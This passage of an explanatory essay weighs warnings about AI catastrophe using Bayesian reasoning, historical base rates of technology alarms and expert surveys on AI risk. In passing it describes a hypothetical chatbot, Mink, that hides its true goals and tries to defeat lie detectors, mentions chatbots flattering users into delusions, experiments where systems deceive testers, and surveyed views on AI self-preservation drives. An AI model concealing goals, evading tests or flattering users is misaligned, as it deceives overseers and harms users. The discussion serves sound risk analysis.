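Andreessen asked what would falsify the warners' hypothesis, and said the usual answer was that nobody can prove it won't happen. Barnett and his co-authors, who run an AI company, say they expected Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be full of evidence, but that it isn't. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it experimentally with current technology.

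MIRI admitted to Cegłowski that the difficulty of testing was "a huge problem". It compared the situation to aircraft design, where a full test of a bad design may kill the pilot, so engineers have to rely more on theory. It also listed five propositions and said that it would be much more sympathetic to him if it stopped believing any one of them. They included these:

- a system can grow more powerful without growing more benevolent;
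- there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that maximise whatever objective they have been given;
- AI can improve itself in a feedback loop, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

Events can count against at least the second and third of these, so the warners' position as a whole is falsifiable. A slow, steady rise in ability would be evidence against claim 3 (a sudden leap by one project), and experiments on trained systems can provide evidence for or against claim 5.

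The complaint is stronger against one argument. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. It ends up wanting something different, but hides this while it is weaker than people and tries to defeat lie detectors. If dangerous systems behave like Mink, good behaviour in tests does not show that they are safe. Yet Samuel's account of their case also draws on bad behaviour, such as chatbots that flattered users into delusions although nobody had trained them to.

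By Bayes' rule, a warner who treats every failed test as strong evidence that an AI system is dangerous must be at least somewhat reassured when a system passes. In an invented example, an onlooker gives a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and expects it to misbehave in tests 60% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. Misbehaviour then raises the estimate to 25%, and good behaviour lowers it to about 5%. If dangerous systems hide so well that they misbehave only 22% of the time, good behaviour barely lowers the estimate, but misbehaviour raises it only to about 11%.

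## Setting a base rate from earlier warnings about technology

People who dismiss AI risk often point out that earlier generations also expected some new technology to ruin them, and it didn't. People who take the risk seriously cite asbestos or the ozone layer, where the warnings were right. Both sides are appealing to a base rate, the starting figure in Bayes' rule, and both have picked the cases that suit them. A few researchers have tried to do better by collecting earlier warnings and counting how many came true. Their results range from none to nearly nine in ten, depending on who counted and how.

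### Decisions that come before the counting

Anyone who builds a reference class has to settle four questions, and each can change the result:

- Which warnings belong? The class might include every public alarm, only those with scientists behind them, or only those about a worldwide catastrophe.
- How does the researcher find them? The cases that come to mind most easily are famous disasters and famous blunders.
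- What counts as coming true? A substance may do some harm, but far less than the warner said.
- What happens to cases that nobody has settled? A researcher can leave them out or treat them as false until someone shows otherwise.

Ideally, someone with no stake in the answer would pick the cases before looking up how they turned out. None of the published attempts fully meets that standard.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

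Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against serious risks before the evidence is complete. Critics say this leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that someone had described as needless regulation, and found 88, most of them from a handful of sources. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

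They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- Southern corn leaf blight, 1971: the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that returned but did much less damage than the year before.
- Swine flu, 1976: the US government set out to vaccinate everyone against an epidemic that never came.
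- Saccharin, 1977: the US required a warning label because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people.
- Food irradiation: US regulators were slow to approve a way of killing germs in food that later reviews found safe for consumers.

The other 84 cases fell into five groups.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
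| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm on which no regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four regulatory false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found among 88 cases are less than 5% of the total, but their count leaves out false warnings that regulators didn't act on, so it doesn't show that warnings are 95% reliable. In 1998, for example, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and ten of his co-authors later withdrew their support for the finding. The false warning did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.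 But health authorities kept recommending the vaccine, so the case was not a regulatory false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition. That definition suits a study of regulators, but someone judging the people who give warnings would have to count the MMR case.

The same table gives very different rates depending on how warnings are counted. If only the real risks and the four accepted false alarms count, 28 of 32 warnings were true, or 88%. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms as false lowers the rate to 65%. That is a little unfair to the warners, because one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. If a warning counts as true only when Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk, the rate is 28 of 88, or 32%.

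Even these figures don't apply to warnings in general. The 88 are complaints about regulation, so the list omits true warnings that nobody disputes and false ones that were ignored. Regulators also act slowly and under legal challenge, so a warning that leads to a ban or a label has usually survived a good deal of scrutiny.

Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the team's criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. For example, the team had treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but stand by the finding that genuine regulatory false alarms are rare.

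Their account of swine flu also shows that a false warning can be reasonable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain scientists then knew of had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Officials suspended the programme that December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

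A better response may have been available, though. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, an option that even someone who fully accepted the warning could prefer. Some officials thought distribution would then take too long, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea.

### The same history scored the other way

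In March 2011 J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he and his colleagues had identified 26 earlier alarms similar to the one over global warming. In *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (2011), Armstrong, Green and Soon reported that none of the 26 had been correct. They concluded that concern about the climate was a political movement.

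*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) describes a method that looked careful. The researchers searched the literature and received 71 suggestions from experts. They kept alarms that forecast a human catastrophe from people's effects on the physical environment, had the support of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. But the 26 alarms on the list include asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, second-hand tobacco smoke, acid rain, radon, and damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Hansen and Tickner count several of these as real risks, and few scientists would now disagree with them about asbestos or ozone.

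In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) checked the two forecasts he knew something about. Armstrong and Green had scored each forecast from −1 (wrong direction) through 0 (little or no effect) to +1 (accurate). They gave radon in homes −1, which taken literally means that breathing radon saves lives, whereas most experts think it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. They also gave −1 to the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer, which Gelman would have scored 0.

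Hansen and Tickner support precautionary regulation, and Armstrong and his colleagues opposed regulation of carbon emissions. Bias probably affected both lists, but Armstrong's is much worse because his team found no truth in the warning about asbestos.

Gelman also raised the problem that radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, whereas the feared effects of climate change had no clear upper limit. He was open to learning about large risks from small ones, as long as the extrapolation was an explicit part of the model. Someone who uses a list of food additives to judge the risk of human extinction from AI is extrapolating much further.

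### Signs that were visible at the start

Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) avoided some of these difficulties. Mazur, a sociologist and engineer at Syracuse University, took his 31 cases from a list that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. The cases were public controversies about the health effects of technology between 1948 and 1971, including fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. Because Lawless had chosen them decades earlier, Mazur could not pick cases to fit a result. Scientists had also had 30 to 50 years to settle most of the questions.

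Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review by the journalist J. W. Anderson, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings from Lawless's list, or 58%, were valid. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 40% and 75% even if the sample were random, which it was not. A warning had to attract public attention to get onto the list, so the study provides little evidence about warnings that nobody heeded.

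Mazur then looked for signs that people could have noticed at the outset:

- The source mattered most. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.
- Warnings that appeared alone were more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health scares.
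- The amount of publicity made no difference. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were true about as often as the rest.

The first finding implies that officials' and advocates' warnings came true less than half the time, since no source can be right more than 100% of the time. But Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), probably the most influential warning on the list, failed on both of the signs that mattered. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a working research scientist, and her book came out soon after the alarms over weedkiller-treated cranberries and the drug thalidomide.

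Anyone who applied Mazur's main sign to warnings about AI risk in 2005 should have doubted them. The warnings came from a small institute that needed donations and from a few essays, without experimental results. The 2023 statement on extinction had far more eminent signatories, but it was an open letter, not a research finding. Experiments in which trained systems deceive their testers come closer to Mazur's best kind of source, although some of the laboratories that run them also sell the systems. The finding about publicity applies to both sides, so heavy press coverage of AI doom is no reason to believe or dismiss it.

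### The Cassandra coefficient

Richard Clarke, once the White House's chief counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, worked backwards from disasters. For their book *Warnings* (2017), they studied disasters that happened after decision-makers ignored an expert's warning, such as the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

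In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke describes how the pair turned the cases into a template, the Cassandra coefficient, for recognising such people in advance. It has 24 factors under four headings:

- the warning, for example whether the event has never happened before or sounds outlandish;
- the decision-makers, for example whether responsibility is spread among many people, or the data are too complex for them;
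- the Cassandra, for example whether he or she is a proven expert, relies on data and has an off-putting personality;
- the critics, for example whether they have a personal or professional stake in rejecting the warning.

*Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017) explains that the analyst is given no formula for producing a number and must judge the factors subjectively.

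Clarke and Eddy then applied the template to seven possible future disasters, including pandemics, asteroid impacts and AI. Their main source on AI was Yudkowsky, who told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act. In an article adapted from the book, they ask whether he is "a modern-day Cassandra". MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* describes an event at which Clarke said a Cassandra has to be a "recognized, acknowledged expert in the field". Yudkowsky would have had trouble meeting that standard, since he had neither a degree nor an academic post.

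The investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor thought Clarke and Eddy's book described Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but found a serious error in its account of other experts' views. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years. According to the reviewer, fewer than half did, and Clarke and Eddy may have confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI.

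His larger complaint was that the book chose warnings already known to be correct. One of its heroes predicted Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but thousands of equally competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company. He chooses investments for a living and ignores most such warnings because the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones. He also applied the coefficient to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's cases. The person who gave the warning scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning itself and the critics low. He concluded that the method would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority.

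Clarke and Eddy mention a few failed warnings, but they built the template from the successes. A likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often the same traits appear in people whose warnings were wrong. Suppose 60% of people who correctly predicted a disaster had off-putting personalities. If 60% of people who predicted disasters that never came had them too, the trait would not help distinguish correct warnings from false ones.

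Many of the factors explain why people ignore a warning but don't show that it is true. False prophecies of unprecedented disaster also describe things that have never happened before, and most sound outlandish, so counting these features in the warner's favour comes close to the Galileo gambit. More usefully, Clarke says that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to find the mistake. People who know their case is weak have more to lose by doing that, so this openness plausibly has a likelihood ratio above 1.

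### Eight warnings compared

Eight well-known cases show how little a warner's status reveals about the outcome.

| Warning | Who gave it | Outsider in what sense | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction, 1933–1939 | Leo Szilard | No steady post; leading physicists doubted the idea | Each atom that a neutron breaks up releases more neutrons | True: the US built the bomb by 1945 |
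| Pesticides, 1962 | Rachel Carson | Trained in biology, but no research post | Chemicals such as DDT persist and build up in food chains | True for wildlife; disputed for cancer in people |
| Famine, 1968 | Paul Ehrlich | A biologist writing about food supply and population | Population grows faster than harvests | False: no famine on the predicted scale |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | Professional chemists, but new to atmospheric science | CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone | True |
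| Swine flu, 1976 | US government scientists | None | A new strain spreads like the 1918 virus | False |
| Self-replicating nanomachines, 1986 | Eric Drexler | No doctorate or faculty post then; many chemists rejected the idea | Tiny machines copy themselves and consume living matter | Unresolved: nobody has built one |
| Collider black holes, 1999–2008 | Walter Wagner | No post in particle physics; physicists rejected the view | A collision creates a black hole that swallows the Earth | False |
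| Y2K bug, 1990s | Peter de Jager and other computer specialists | None | Software that stores years as two digits reads 2000 as 1900 | Disputed: few failures after extensive repairs |

The eight warnings are all famous, so the share that proved true can't be used as a base rate. But outsiders gave both true and false warnings, and government scientists were wrong about swine flu.

All eight warners also had a mechanism. Szilard differs from Wagner in how his mechanism fared when other people checked it. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the chain reaction shortly afterwards, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. In early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, Enrico Fermi still called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When asked what he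 meant, he said perhaps 10%, and his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means people may die of it. That March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found in an experiment at Columbia University that uranium does release extra neutrons, and others confirmed it.

Physicists could check Wagner's mechanism without switching the collider on, and it failed. They pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and much denser stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and those bodies are still there.

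Ehrlich's case shows that an argument can have a sound central step and still produce a false forecast because something outside it changes. Population was growing quickly, and people would have starved if harvests had stayed the same. But Ehrlich underestimated how fast new varieties of wheat and rice would raise yields, and birth rates later fell too.

Carson's case shows why it helps to split a warning into separate claims. Armstrong and colleagues scored her as wrong because, in their view, nobody has shown that DDT harmed people. Hansen and Tickner counted DDT as a real risk. These verdicts partly concern different claims, because much of *Silent Spring* was about birds and other wildlife. Carson was largely right about those.

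### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before 1 January 2000, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion or more, and then very little went wrong. Clarke and Eddy's book treats Y2K as a failed warning, according to a review by Bayesian Investor. The reviewer adds that people who listen to a Cassandra will later play down the risk she helped them avert.

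A warning of this kind is a conditional forecast that disaster will follow if nobody acts. Suppose that a true warning leads to disaster 90% of the time when people ignore it and 10% of the time when they act on it, and that a false warning never does. An onlooker initially thinks the warning is 50% likely to be true. If no disaster follows, that probability falls to about 9% if people ignored the warning, but only to about 47% if they acted on it. The absence of disaster after a strong response is therefore almost no evidence against the warner.

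That gives warners an easy excuse, because they can always say the warning worked. One way to check is to compare places that responded with places that didn't. Italy and South Korea did much less about Y2K than the United States and also had few serious failures, so some of the American spending was probably unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries also used software that American companies had already repaired.

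Scientists can also observe the mechanism before the response takes effect. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, so the case that the treaty prevented harm doesn't rest on Molina and Rowland's word alone.

Timing can rule out the excuse that a warning prevented the disaster it predicted. High-yield wheat, developed through research that began in the 1940s, was already spreading through India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* appeared in 1968, so his warning can't be credited with the harvests that proved it wrong.

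A warning can also help cause what it describes. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard was right that such a bomb was physically possible, but Germany never came close to building one, and the American programme that followed produced the first bombs. The founders of some AI companies reasoned similarly when they decided that careful people should build the technology first.

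### A rule that is right 99.9% of the time

An onlooker who rejects every alarming prediction will usually be right, since most of them fail, but the rejection is no evidence about whether a particular prediction is true. Scott Alexander illustrated this in a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten with a security guard at a shop that hardly ever gets robbed. Whenever the guard hears a noise, he assumes it is the wind, and he is right 99.9% of the time. A rock with the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" on it would be accurate exactly as often. The guard's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he would give it whether or not there was a robber.

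Alexander's longest example is about an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Honest volcanologists study the lava and sometimes worry. Others secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the people who are always calm and nearly always right. After 500 years, only rock-readers are left, and then the volcano erupts.

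The story is quite believable. If a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, the chance that it stays quiet for 500 years is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, so the rock-readers would probably have had a perfect record over that time.

Alexander thinks the greater harm is false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen consults several experts, hears them all agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. If the experts were all using the same rule of thumb, that person should have stayed at 99.9%, because their agreement added no evidence, as in Goldman's example of the expert who blindly follows another.

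He still recommends the rock to people who are often tempted by strange ideas, and Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that in some places a rule that almost always works is fine, if that is all one wants. Whether it is good enough depends on how much damage the exceptions do, and a shop can survive one burglary in twenty years.

The objection applies to warners too. Someone who predicts disaster from every new technology will eventually be right, but their predictions don't help anyone tell which technologies are dangerous. An onlooker can judge whether a skeptic or a warner adds information by checking what they said about other technologies. If either one took the ozone warning seriously and dismissed the collider warning, they have shown some ability to tell sound warnings from unsound ones.

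### Choosing a starting rate for AI

The right starting rate depends on the claim about AI. A modest claim is that advanced AI creates a real hazard of roughly the kind the warners describe, which could do serious harm. For that claim, Mazur's rate of 58% and the 32% and 65% from Hansen and Tickner's table suggest a starting rate between about a third and two thirds. That range suits warnings that had become public controversies and had some scientists behind them. AI risk fitted that description by about 2015, but hardly did in 2000.

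For a worldwide catastrophe, the lists are much less help, because almost all the confirmed warnings concerned smaller harms. A rough method is Laplace's rule of succession. If a class contains n settled cases and s of them came true, the rule estimates the chance for the next one as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of 8 earlier warnings came true, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 10% chance of coming true. If none of 98 did, the chance is 1%. It is hard to count the warnings of worldwide catastrophe from a particular technology that offered a mechanism other people could examine. Eight seems too few, and nobody appears to have compiled a list of a hundred. A starting rate between 1% and 10% therefore looks defensible.

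One weakness of the rule is that it assumes every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, which strongly affects the estimate when there are few cases. It also needs settled cases, and the most obvious comparison, the danger of nuclear war, is still unsettled. Nobody could ever record that a warning of extinction was correct, because nobody would be left to do so. A perfect record of survival is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although smaller global catastrophes would have left survivors to count them.

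Counting religious prophecies of the end of the world, hundreds of which have failed, can bring the base rate well below 1%. A starting rate of 0.5% corresponds to 198 failures and no successes. The usual reason for excluding the prophecies is that they gave no mechanism anyone could check. But someone who thinks belief in AI risk is a religion in disguise will want to include them, so people who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about which predictions to count.

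AI resembles some of the eight cases more than others. The early AI warners, like Szilard and Drexler, described machines that did not yet exist. Drexler's warning has not come true so far because nobody has built the machines, but AI is already capable enough that its warners are unlikely to be wrong for that reason alone. Some of the people who worry about AI also understand the technology as well as anyone, as Szilard did. But no experiment has yet settled the question, as the Columbia measurement did for Szilard, and no natural record can rule out the danger, as cosmic rays did for colliders.

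An AI system like Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary Mink would change its behaviour when people were watching it. None of the technologies in the table, including CFCs, does this.

These comparisons can refine a starting rate, but an onlooker should count each fact only once. Suppose someone starts at 10% instead of 1% because eminent scientists endorse the warning, and then triples the odds for the same reason. The estimate rises to 25%, although the 10% already included the effect of the endorsement.

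## Finding out what experts think, and whether there is a consensus

Warners and skeptics both say that the experts are on their side. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opens its summary with "Experts agree". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. But *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's report on a large University College London survey, gives the answer "our survey suggests not".

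Nobody can tell who the dissenters are without knowing what most experts believe. The three claims conflict less than they seem to, because pollsters asked different people different questions.

### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel regularly polls AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It also polls members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a year or two.

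In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts' median answers were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The question doesn't quite match AI risk as defined here, because it leaves out a future in which machines take permanent control without killing that many people, and it can include disasters that people cause by misusing AI.

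The experts' answers depended heavily on the pace of AI progress they were told to assume. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Most of them expect a serious accident or attack, but very few think a global catastrophe is likely.

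A few weeks earlier, the panel had answered questions about when AGI would arrive, which the institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did, the median date was 2050. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The survey also found that 57.5% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

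Questions about what a panel will later agree on are easy to misreport. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an early report after readers objected that it had confused forecasts of panelists' opinions with forecasts of events.

The experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI laboratories that superintelligence was imminent.

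Two other surveys from 2026 asked about policy and priorities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour that because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result is better evidence about claim 7, on remedies, than about claim 6, on catastrophe. The 350 experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* named job losses, democratic backsliding and companies' power over their regulators among their top concerns.

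### Tools or agents

LEAP shows how much experts disagree, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, only 10 were safety researchers.

The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued over much the same distinction in 2012.

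| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

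The first and third rows add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think that Yudkowsky exaggerates and want colleagues to work on the problem.

Field also asked how well respondents knew some basic terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind claim 4, on power-seeking. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

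The people who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain the concepts better. But the cause could run the other way, since someone who finds the first article on AI risk unconvincing has little reason to read a second. The result still makes experts' lack of worry weaker evidence against claim 4, because a researcher who has never come across the argument for it can't have found a mistake in it. The survey had a 10% response rate and included few safety researchers, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

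### Thousands of authors

The most quoted survey is older and much larger. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

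The answers depended on the wording. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Dates varied even more with the wording. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. Experts with firm, well-worked-out estimates would not answer like this, so an onlooker should read the 5% as "unlikely, but not negligible".

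People often suspect that mostly worried researchers replied. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested for this by comparing response rates among different groups of researchers, and found that most of the rates were similar. The check can't rule out that those who replied differed in opinion from those who didn't, in ways unrelated to those groups. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays critics' complaint that effective altruism, which has made AI one of its main causes, draws attention away from harms AI already causes. That is an objection to the priorities behind the survey and gives no reason to think the 5% is wrong.

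The respondents gave clearer answers about research than about probabilities. A small majority called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and a similar majority thought it harder than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted safety research to be prioritized more. They disagreed about whether slower progress would be better for humanity. The majority for slowing down in Sandle's report may therefore reflect a real change since 2023, although different people answered a different question.

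The University College London survey shows that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about most, but this is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction. Its researchers asked AI experts in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 7.1% for jobs. The question measures what comes first to mind, so a researcher who puts extinction at 5% and mass unemployment at 60% could reasonably answer "jobs".

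### Experts against forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or other large risks. Hadshar explains that the tournament's four stages gave participants a reason to persuade one another as well as to predict accurately. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes both groups as having a distinctive claim to know about humanity's future.

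AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of argument. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, their estimates were 12% and about 2%.

One way to judge which group to trust is to score their forecasts on questions that have since been settled. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

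Experts have kept underestimating AI progress. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of over 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

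These errors are a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner than the surveys suggest. They don't show that the experts are wrong about claims 4 and 5, because a person can misjudge the speed of a technology and still be right about its dangers. But the experts' answers on the two subjects are connected. Someone who now thinks LEAP's rapid scenario is more likely should take 10% as the panel's estimate for 2100, rather than the headline 5%.

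### Who counts as an expert

Each group has some of the relevant knowledge. People who build models know how training works and what today's systems can do, but Field's results suggest that many of them have not studied the arguments about danger. Specialists in AI risk know those arguments, though the ones Field surveyed knew slightly less about some standard machine-learning methods. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and the superforecasters' proven record covers only questions that resolve within a few years.

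| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at AI conferences, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 5% |
| 59 leaders of work on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

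The 59 leaders were attending a meeting about existential risk, and people who think a danger is small seldom choose to work on it. A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose 1,000 young researchers read the same arguments, after which 100 of them put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 2%. Half of the worried researchers take jobs in AI safety, as do 2% of the others. The safety field then has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones, so its median estimate is 30%. The median among the 932 who went elsewhere is 2%, even though both groups have the same information.

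Audiences select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who came to a discussion at Harvard University a version of the AI Impacts question. Their average answer before the discussion was 50.5%.

Among people who build AI, selection mostly works in the other direction, because someone who thinks a product may kill everyone will often refuse to work on it. People also prefer not to believe that their job is harmful. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. The 18 respondents from industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The leading laboratories are a partial exception, because people who already knew the warners' arguments founded several of them and may have hired others who took those arguments seriously. Shared funders and friends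 can also make experts' opinions less independent than they look.

Selection explains why the groups' averages differ, but not which average is closer to the truth. Geologists who study earthquakes also chose their subject, and they are still the right people to ask about earthquakes. Outsiders can learn more from people who changed their minds after choosing their careers, as Hinton did, and from disagreement within groups that selection should have made like-minded.

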